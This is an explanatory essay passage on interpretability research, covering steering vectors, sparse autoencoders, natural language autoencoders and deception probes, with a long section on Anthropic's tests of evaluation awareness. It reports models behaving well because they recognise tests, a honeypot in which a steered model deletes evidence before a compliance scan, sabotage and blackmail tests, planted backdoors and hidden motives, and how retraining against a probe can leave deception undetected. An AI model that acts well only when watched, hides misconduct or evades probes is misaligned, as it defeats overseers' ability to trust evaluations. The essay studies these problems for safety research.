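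The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) tests steering, in which a method has to make a model include a concept, such as baseball, in its answers to ordinary instructions. GPT-4o gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that discusses baseball fluently but ignores the instruction scores zero. SAE features did worse than simple baselines, and asking the model to mention the concept worked much better than any intervention on its activations.

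Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the labels were partly to blame, since *AxBench* had used labels that language models generated automatically. They instead labelled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. A feature got the label "baseball" if it was active on many words in posts with that tag and on few words elsewhere. After removing rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all.

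With these changes, SAE features came close to LoRA, a common way to retrain a model with little compute. They still fell short of prompting, although Jørgensen and Hansen point out that this comparison is a little unfair because developers train models to follow prompts. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that a typical one does, because they selected the best. The approach also uses labels from people, so it loses part of the original advantage of not needing labels.

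Some of the poor performance therefore came from misusing the method, much as Pauli discarded the orbits he needed for H₂⁺. The DeepMind result is harder to explain this way, since a probe and an SAE start from the same activations. Lee and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a refusal feature found in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. The method depends on its training text, and safety work often involves text that nobody has seen before.

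### Are single neurons legible after all?

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped produce some of the evidence for this, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread it. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

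In the second famous example, from a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Cammarata and others, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. The new interpretation, as the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) explains in *推翻一切！* (2026), is that the "dog" neurons respond to any symmetrical object facing the camera.

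Cammarata also reports a new experiment in which, with ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. In another experiment, which Leiphone describes, he reduced a layer's 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Under the superposition hypothesis, one would expect unrelated things to share a neuron. Instead, each of the ten covered a broader category, such as curves at any angle. This counts against superposition in that layer but may not be decisive. As the small example shows, packing helps only if the features rarely occur together, and curves are common in images.

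For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model. Better tools and newer models account for some of the change, but a more generous idea of what counts as one job may also contribute. He describes a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but enough sensible steps can connect almost any two things. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on where one sets the thresholds.

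Predictions are a better test than such counts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. A second model, given these descriptions, could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text makes this fairly easy. In a harder test, they switched off a neuron and replaced it with a simulation based only on its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

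*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in a Llama model that helps produce the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. But when Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

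Tigges and colleagues' model divides its neurons into many "experts" and uses only a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this figure leaves out neurons that are always on, and that about 18% of the active neurons remain when those are included. inneratom-ai also tested 23 models and found that larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody can follow an explanation with that many parts, even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

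The same figures show that some form of superposition is unavoidable. If 286,000 neurons are 21.5% of the total, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed direction to a running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, and in this model the list has only 5,376 entries. At most 5,376 directions can therefore be perpendicular to one another, so most of the neurons' directions must overlap. Researchers usually look for refusal directions in this list, and they train many of their SAEs on it. Dictionaries may still be needed for the list even if Cammarata is right about the neurons.

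*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and agrees that some readers have taken it too far.

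Neurons also need to be tested against baselines. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons with an AI agent or a simple similarity search. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods.

### Which findings are contradictions?

| Finding | What it conflicts with | Verdict |
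|---|---|---|
| Different seeds give different features | A definite list of features | Contradiction, at least for the unstable features |
| Features split and merge | Indivisible features | Contradiction |
| Days of the week form a circle | One direction for each feature | Contradicts the strong linear hypothesis but not the weak one |
| Untrained networks give plausible features | The use of explanation scores as proof of learned concepts | Error of use |
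| SAE features steer poorly in *AxBench* | Claims about usefulness | Partly an error of use, because better labels helped |
| SAE probes do badly on new kinds of requests | Claims about usefulness | Limit of the method |
| Most neurons seem legible | Superposition inside neurons, the original reason for using SAEs | Unsettled |

The contradictions all concern the interpretation of the dictionary. Researchers can remove them without changing the algorithm by giving up the idea of a single list of indivisible features. They can still say that a direction changes a model's behaviour, because they can measure that. But if the dictionary has no feature for lying, they can't conclude that the model has no representation of lying, since training the autoencoder with another random seed might have produced that feature.

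Bohr's colleagues needed the orbits to calculate the energies, so they could not drop the doubtful assumption and keep the method until Kramers and Heisenberg had found formulas without orbits. Interpretability researchers can already drop their doubtful assumptions and keep using sparse autoencoders, but they have to give up the conclusions that would matter most for safety.

### No list of true features to check against

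A spectroscopist could measure the wavelength of hydrogen's red line without knowing anything about Bohr's theory. The corresponding measurement for an SAE would be a list of the features the network uses, which researchers usually don't have. They can measure how well an SAE rebuilds the activations, how much the model's predictions worsen when the rebuilt activations replace the originals, and how well people or models can explain the features. But quite different sets of features can rebuild the activations well, and features from untrained networks can get good explanation scores.

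Lee and colleagues propose that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The Bohr–Sommerfeld rules would have met these standards fairly well. Their failure on helium showed that they were falsifiable. Anyone who applied them to hydrogen got the same energies, though not always the same orbits. They also predicted new lines of ionised helium, which Evans found.

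SAEs do less well. Lee and colleagues give three reasons why claims about features are hard to refute:

- Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once.
- The same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one.
- Several different features can appear to control the same behaviour.

The seed experiments show that the features are only partly reproducible. Prediction is the most promising of the three standards. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled their features before checking whether steering with them produced the labelled concepts, which it could easily have failed to do.

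Even a claim that holds up on every available example can be wrong. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article might respond to doctors, which would be evidence of bias, or to men, which would be correct grammar. Testing it on a sentence about a female doctor would distinguish the two. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) similarly argues that, to count as a measurement, a direct reading of a neuron should come with a stated set of inputs, a unit, a resolution and conditions for its use. The same rule would suit SAE features, whose labels often omit the kind of text they came from.

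This matters because an early aim of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it, including in situations unlike the training data, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire. A description that predicts a neuron's activations in ordinary text may not hold in such situations.

Researchers can create a partial answer key by training a model to have a hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor that a certain phrase triggers, and then asking someone else to find it. Shone and Dunlap did this with several altered models and found that neurons helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviour. The auditor's answer can be plainly right or wrong, as a predicted wavelength can. But the test covers only behaviours that someone thought to plant, and these may be easier to find than behaviours a model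 picks up in ordinary training.

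## Steering vectors and activation readers in safety tests: using methods without waiting for theory

AI companies already use interpretability methods to test models before release, although nobody has settled what a feature is. Anthropic has used steering vectors, and more recently a tool that describes activations in words, to investigate whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

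### From two prompts to a steering vector

The simplest recipe for a steering vector needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report on a model from September 2025, includes this pair:

- "The following is a fictional scenario."
- "The following is a real scenario."

Researchers run the model on each prompt, record a layer's activations at the last token, and subtract the second list from the first. With three numbers instead of thousands, the result might be

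(2.0, 0.5, 1.0) − (0.4, 0.5, 1.2) = (1.6, 0, −0.2).

Whatever the prompts have in common, such as being short English sentences, largely cancels. The difference is a vector v that points from "real" towards "fictional". To make the model process a scenario as if it were real, researchers subtract a multiple of v from the activations h at every token:

h′ = h − αv.

If h is (1.8, 2.0, 0.3) and α is 0.5, then h′ is (1.0, 2.0, 0.4). If α is too small, nothing visible happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense.

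The vector isolates one concept only if the prompts differ in nothing else. The word "fictional" may also add associations with novels or playfulness to v. Averaging over many pairs helps if the unwanted differences vary from pair to pair.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 tests

Anthropic tests its models with honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been sharing trade secrets with students. The assistant learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record.

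Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions on 100 such prompts, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, took them on about 11%. But over 80% of Sonnet 4.5's responses also included a remark that the scenario looked like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If this awareness caused the good behavior, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

Anthropic compared an early version of the model with the final one and found that several SAE features had become much more active on the misalignment tests, including features for fake or suspicious content and for fictional content. The researchers then subtracted 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were SAE features and four came from pairs of prompts.

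All 14 vectors made the model less likely to mention a test. With the most effective vectors, misaligned actions rose to 8–9%, while most of the others gave between 0 and 5%. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features scaled to the same size. These reduced mentions of tests less and produced no misaligned actions, so the effect was not simply due to disturbing the model.

| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, strongest steering | Sonnet 4 |
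|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Ten control vectors, each tested on 100 prompts, produced no misaligned actions in about 1,000 responses, so a rate of 8 or 9 in 100 is unlikely to be chance. However, it is the highest result from 14 vectors, and the researchers adjusted the steering strength to get large effects without garbled output. That is sensible when the aim is to find bad behaviour, but 8–9% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. Anthropic stresses that the steered model never did worse than Sonnet 4. The honeypot results are weak reassurance because 9 and 11 in 100 are too close to tell apart, but the research sabotage results are more convincing.

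An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the same steering and sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness accounts for part, but not all, of the improvement during training.

### What did the steering change inside the model?

The experiment shows that some directions affect both the model's mentions of tests and its behaviour, but not what those directions represent. Anthropic cannot rule out that a vector mixes recognition of tests with something about ethics, but considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the feature descriptions refer to good or bad behaviour.

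Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In the trade-secrets scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. The steered model deleted them without discussing whether it should, although the model usually has such a discussion when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic takes this difference as suggestive evidence that unspoken evaluation awareness contributed to the refusal, but impaired reasoning might also explain why the steered model deleted the files.

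The feature for suspicious content may also have an everyday function, since a model may need to notice that something is wrong with a manipulative request in order to refuse it, both in tests and in ordinary use. A bank clerk who stopped suspecting fraud would help more fraudsters, but that would not mean the clerk had only been honest for show.

Steering shows what effect a direction can have, but doesn't measure how large that effect normally is. To study that, Anthropic took 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier version and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the rest, the features' activity predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so the features explain at most a small part of why the model behaves well on one occasion and badly on another.

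Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* points out that the results do not suggest the model is secretly misaligned. Anthropic notes that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

Researchers can check the method on models whose behaviour they have designed. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua describes training models to act differently under evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports Hua and colleagues' finding that steering can shift such behaviour towards what the model does in ordinary use. But in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), steering vectors did less well than a simple baseline, a sentence added to the prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation. That sentence nearly eliminated the behaviour the researchers had trained the model to show in tests.

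### Putting activations into words

A steering vector can only test an idea that someone has already had. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a more open-ended method at Anthropic in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations h from a single token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to work out the original activations. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h by reducing

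‖h − ĥ‖².

This is the same reconstruction error as in an SAE, but with English text in the middle instead of a list of feature strengths. The formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style.

An NLA's score is the fraction of variance it explains, which is 0 for always guessing the average activations and 1 for a perfect copy. The NLAs scored 0.6–0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the average guess's error. The typical distance from the true activations is then √0.3, or about 55%, of that guess's distance, so the reconstruction still lacks much of the detail.

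One test used the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 continues with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had started the second. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. Adding this difference to the model's activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

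The researchers also looked for evaluation awareness that the model did not mention. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the NLA's text for any of them referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

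The percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If each token independently had a 1% chance of triggering a reference to a test, sampling 50 tokens per response would flag 39% of responses, and sampling 10 would flag 10%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only for comparisons.

### Is the wording invented?

Some of the NLA's claims are certainly false. In one example, it described a passage about Korean historical records and named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such an error can even help the reconstruction, because the title indicates that the subject is Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

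*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The original text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the NLAs' claims. But a separate language model that saw only an NLA's output picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

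These figures probably overstate how often NLAs are wrong about the model, because they come from checking claims against the text, which works only for claims about the text. For example, the text so far did not support the verbalizer's claim that the couplet would end in "rabbit", but the steering experiment suggests that the claim was right.

Claims about the model's own state are harder to check. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the words identify the activations, much as a passport number identifies a person without describing them. They similarly argue that if the activations record only that a prompt is oddly artificial, steering and more realistic prompts could change the NLA's output just as they would if the model believed it was being tested.

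This is a strong objection to reading the text literally, and Sommerfeld's fine-structure formula shows how easily a wrong picture can pass a numerical test. The objection is weaker against using NLAs to find ideas worth checking. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's text kept describing the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, so they did not have to trust the NLA's wording.

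*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of NLAs. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the NLA paper. They collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use and measured which changes to the prompt made them disappear. For example, the model Gemma misread a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b". An AI agent then had to predict whether a given change would affect the behaviour, using either the conversation alone or the conversation and an interpretability tool.

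NLAs did not improve the agent's predictions, and neither did SAEs or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). The NLA's text usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents a model with a deliberately planted hidden motive, and agents with an NLA could find it without seeing the training data. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because they add something conspicuous to the activations that is absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, so a tool that reports it adds little. If they are right, success on planted behaviours will exaggerate how useful the tools are on ordinary models.

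### Should researchers aim for results or understanding?

In December 2025, Neel Nanda announced that his interpretability team at Google DeepMind had moved to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of SAEs without knowing how much a better score mattered. It now chooses a measurable task where success would show real progress towards safety, and uses the simplest method that works. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is its main example.

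In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can expose mistaken assumptions all at once. His main argument is that future AI may differ greatly from today's models, and someone who knows why a method works is more likely to know when it will stop working. Kirchhoff's diffraction formula supports his argument, since the later explanation of its success also shows where it fails.

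One commenter on Gao's essay argues that full understanding is impossible because a model contains more detail than any person can hold. Answering even a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the answer. "Ambitious" researchers who settle for merely good answers are therefore doing much the same as the pragmatists. Gao concedes that full understanding may be out of reach, but argues that researchers can still measure progress towards it. For instance, they can replace a model's activations with simulated ones based on an explanation and see how much worse the model performs. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind.

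The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, criticises the pragmatists on different grounds. He argues that interpretability researchers do extra work to look inside a model, but compete with people who only look at its outputs. Methods survive if they raise a score, whether or not they explain how the model works. In yogesh's view, NLAs may do neither, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which words, and the words may describe thoughts that the model never had.

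The pragmatists can answer that researchers also learn from tasks. The DeepMind team learned more from finding that SAE probes did badly on unfamiliar requests than from any reconstruction score. Similarly, physicists learned from measurements of refraction which frequencies were wrong in the orbit theory. But yogesh's worry is justified when a field relies on one score, just as fine structure alone was a poor guide to the merits of Schrödinger's 1925 equation.

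The pragmatic approach has a more basic difficulty, which Karvonen and colleagues raise about their own test. People most need interpretability when they have no other way to check the answer, as with unspoken evaluation awareness, and in those cases a task with known answers can only be a stand-in. This is a good reason to fund some of the research Gao wants. But a company that has to decide next month whether to release a model can't use the results of that research yet, so it has little choice but to use the pragmatic methods.

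### New models every few months

Hydrogen has the same spectrum now as in 1913, so physicists could spend decades testing theories on the same lines. Language models are replaced much sooner. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on 9 June. A vector is specific to one model's activations, so researchers usually have to compute a new one for each model, though they hope to reuse the method for finding it.

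The method for reducing evaluation awareness carried over only partly from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. In longer test conversations with Sonnet 4.5, the vector for fictional versus real scenarios was among those that increased several kinds of bad behaviour. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a vector made from the same two sentences had a much smaller effect. Only one vector, which contrasted testing with ordinary conversation, increased misbehaviour moderately. The controls this time were vectors made from neutral pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. On the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever vector the researchers used.

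Opus 4.6 may be better behaved, or the vectors may have missed whatever it uses to recognise tests. The results fit both explanations. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), steering two other models away from evaluation awareness did not increase their bias towards self-preservation, and this result is ambiguous in the same way.

Evaluation awareness may also change as models grow. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) concludes that larger models respond less to a prompt's format and more to its context. A method developed on a small model could therefore track layout, such as multiple-choice options, and miss what a larger model responds to. Evaluation awareness may not be a single ability, according to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026). Even so, steering one small Llama model along a single direction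 affected three different tasks, while steering it along random vectors did not.

The results for probes are also mixed. *Rift* (2026) trained deception probes on one family of models and tested them on others, after converting the activations to a common form. On average, the probes ranked a deceptive example above an honest one 93% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes on ten sets of deceptive responses and argues that different kinds of deception need different probes. Probes may therefore transfer more easily between models than between kinds of deception.

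*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that existing probe designs performed poorly when moved from short inputs to long ones, and introduced new designs that handle the change. NLAs seem to transfer reasonably well between closely related models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied them to models retrained to conceal a secret word. The NLAs recovered the word in most cases from the difference between the original and retrained models' activations.

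### Detectors under pressure

Unlike an atom's spectrum, which stays the same when physicists learn to read it, a model's activations might change if its developers use the readings to decide how to train it. One commenter on Gao's essay considers this the main limit on pragmatic methods, because acting on a signal favors models that do not show it.

Suppose a probe flags a model as deceptive, and its developers retrain it until the probe stops flagging it. Each round of retraining has a 30% chance of removing the deception and a 10% chance of changing the activations so that the probe misses it. Otherwise the probe still flags the model and the developers try again. Once the probe stops flagging the model, the chance that the model is still deceptive is 10/(30 + 10), or 25%, even if the probe was almost perfect on models that hadn't been retrained this way.

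The numbers are invented, and we don't yet know how quickly real detectors would degrade. The same commenter expects the problem to develop more slowly if developers use a detector only to choose between finished models, rather than training against it. But selection still favours whatever the detector misses, and the effect grows with the number of models developers reject.

Something similar may already have happened to tests of behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 did better on the honeypots than its early version partly because it had become better at recognising them during training. This could have happened without anyone intending it, since training can improve a test result in any way that works. Developers can protect a detector by using it only for a final check, not in training or selection. If the model fails that check and they retrain it in response, they need a different detector for the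 next check.

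## Proposed theories of what networks learn: what could replace the current rules

Interpretability researchers disagree about what a feature is and about the state of their field. Many call the field pre-paradigmatic, but Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that it has had a shared framework all along, which is now in crisis. If so, the field is more like atomic physics in the early 1920s than the usual label implies.

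### An inherited framework in crisis

Sharkey thinks the framework came from neuroscience. Researchers in both fields assume that networks represent things, that many neurons can share a representation, and that representations add up linearly. They also use similar methods. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel looked for the images that made a cat's neurons fire most, and interpretability researchers do the same with artificial neurons. Neuroscientists cool or burn part of a brain to see what stops working, while interpretability researchers set activations to zero. Sparse coding, the idea behind SAEs, also comes from neuroscience.

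Sharkey divides the field's history into two waves. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers mostly studied single neurons, but neurons that respond to unrelated things eventually hindered this work. The second wave began in 2022 with work on superposition, and SAEs soon followed. Problems such as feature splitting then accumulated, and Sharkey thinks Google DeepMind's disappointing results with SAE probes in 2025 turned them into a crisis.

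In the comments, Adam Shai agrees that neuroscience lacks the right framework. As weak evidence, Shai notes that experiments on language models have been easy for several years, yet the existing framework hasn't taken researchers very far. But Shai doubts Sharkey's proposed remedy, which is to decompose a network's parameters (its weights) instead of its activations. To show why, Shai copied Sharkey's description and replaced "parameter" with "activation". The result still read like an argument for a new paradigm. Shai also asked how that label changes what researchers should do.

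Sharkey replied that parameter decomposition is not yet a paradigm, or even a third wave, and keeps most of the second wave's ideas. Sharkey also conceded that the label may have few practical consequences. Much of the dispute is about words. But physicists knew that any new theory of the atom had to give helium's ionization energy as 24.6 eV, while interpretability researchers have not agreed on a number that a new theory of features has to give.

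A theory that replaces the current rules should recover the successes of existing methods, explain their failures and predict something new. Matrix mechanics did all three within a few years. It gave hydrogen's energies and Kramers's dispersion formula, and explained the missing half quantum. It also led physicists to expect two forms of hydrogen gas, which chemists demonstrated in 1929.

### Splitting the weights

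In parameter decomposition the basic object is a mechanism, a piece of the network's weights that does one job. Sharkey defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a paper that Sharkey co-wrote, split each weight matrix W into a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each term, or subcomponent, measures how far the activations point along v and adds a corresponding amount of u to the output. Δ is what the other terms leave over, and training keeps it small.

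There are many ways to split a matrix into parts that add up to it. Suppose W turns the activations (x, y) into (2x, 3y). One split has parts that output (2x, 0) and (0, 3y). Another has parts that output (x + y) × (1, 1.5) and (x − y) × (1, −1.5). For the activations (1, 0), the first split needs only one of its parts, because the other outputs zero, while the second split needs both. If only one of x and y is usually active, the method favors the first split.

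A second network estimates which subcomponents the model needs for each token. Researchers must be able to delete the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the model's output much. During training, a search procedure looks for the combination of deletions that changes the output most.

This strict condition rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Without it, one could invent a separate component for every training text, each giving the right output for that text alone, and the decomposition would look perfect. Under the condition, such a decomposition would fail, because switching some of the supposedly unnecessary components back on would ruin the output.

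Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token. To test for feature splitting, they repeated the training with half to four times the original number of subcomponents available. The number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation, the number grew roughly in step with dictionary size. In this model, feature splitting seems to come from the older methods rather than the network.

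The method also works on attention layers, which move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, and researchers usually study one head at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of subcomponents that directed attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed this in all of those heads, so a single head was the wrong unit for studying this behaviour.

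They also edited the model by hand. One subcomponent was active when the model was about to complete an emoticon, and they changed it so that the model would write "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary retraining on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. They had chosen this task because it seemed to involve few subcomponents.

The decomposition is still quite inaccurate. When Bushnaq and colleagues deleted the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 8–27% of its original training compute, depending on the deletion method. Its output also changed much more when they searched longer for damaging combinations. On a measure where 0 means identical predictions, the difference rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40.2 after 320. Some robustness to deletion is necessary, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't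 know how much.

Later results cast doubt on the claim by Bushnaq and colleagues, in a forum post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that their approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested the method on models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. They showed a language model four examples that activated a subcomponent and one that belonged to a different subcomponent, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues scored 20% and 22%, while Cao and colleagues' own method scored 62% and 57%.

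Cao and colleagues decomposed only one matrix in each model and trained the rival method themselves, so its inventors might get better results. But the rival method scored near chance even in cases where a subcomponent was clearly important.

Cao and colleagues tie each piece of the weights to a feature in the activations, because the weights alone do not determine how to split them. They used this method to recover much of a circuit that other researchers had already found in GPT-2. The circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found components for repeated names, and deleting one pair of components from the weights suppressed a known step of the computation.

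This success strengthens Shai's objection. To make parameter decomposition work on larger models, Cao and colleagues brought back activation features much like an SAE's. They also dropped the requirement that researchers be able to delete unneeded parts in any combination, which was the main protection against feature splitting.

### Training networks with fewer connections

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to explain. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. The basic unit of their explanation is a circuit made of neurons and the few connections between them. A person can follow each connection because each neuron has only a handful. In an ordinary network, a neuron may receive input from thousands of others, so even a complete diagram of its connections explains little.

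Gao and colleagues gave the models simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the right kind of quotation mark. They then removed as much of each network as they could while preserving its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar quality. One circuit tracked nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text, so the researchers correctly predicted that very long lists would confuse the model.

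These sparse networks need much more compute than ordinary ones with the same ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to make them larger while keeping them easy to interpret. Companies also need to understand the models they already have, and a circuit found in a sparse network may not show how an ordinary network does the same task. Gao and colleagues have tried linking sparse networks to existing ones, with only preliminary results so far.

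### Laws of training

Simon and colleagues call their proposed theory learning mechanics. They study how training changes a network and look for laws about summary quantities, such as average error, rather than individual weights. They want theorists to derive these laws from the equations of training and check them by experiment.

Their clearest example concerns sharpness, which measures how steeply the training error curves in its most curved direction. Along one direction x, we can approximate the error as ½sx², where s is the sharpness. The slope is then sx. Gradient descent, the basic training procedure, takes a step downhill in proportion to the slope, so it changes x to

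x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x,

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1 and s = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x jumps from side to side but gets closer to the minimum. With s = 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5 and the jumps grow. The boundary is at s = 2/η, which is 20 in this case.

In experiments with three kinds of image-recognition network, the sharpness rose to about this boundary, 2/η, and stayed there without causing training to fail. Doubling the learning rate therefore halves the final sharpness. Theorists can explain why the sharpness stops rising. Near the boundary, the growing jumps push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers it. But they can't yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks. The simple law also assumes that every step uses all the training data, whereas developers of language models use a small batch at a time.

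Other laws resemble Balmer's formula before Bohr explained it. The error of a large model falls as a power of its size, its training data and the compute used, but no theory reliably predicts the exponents. Some theoretical results already have practical uses. For example, theorists have worked out how to scale a network's settings with its width, so developers can find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one.

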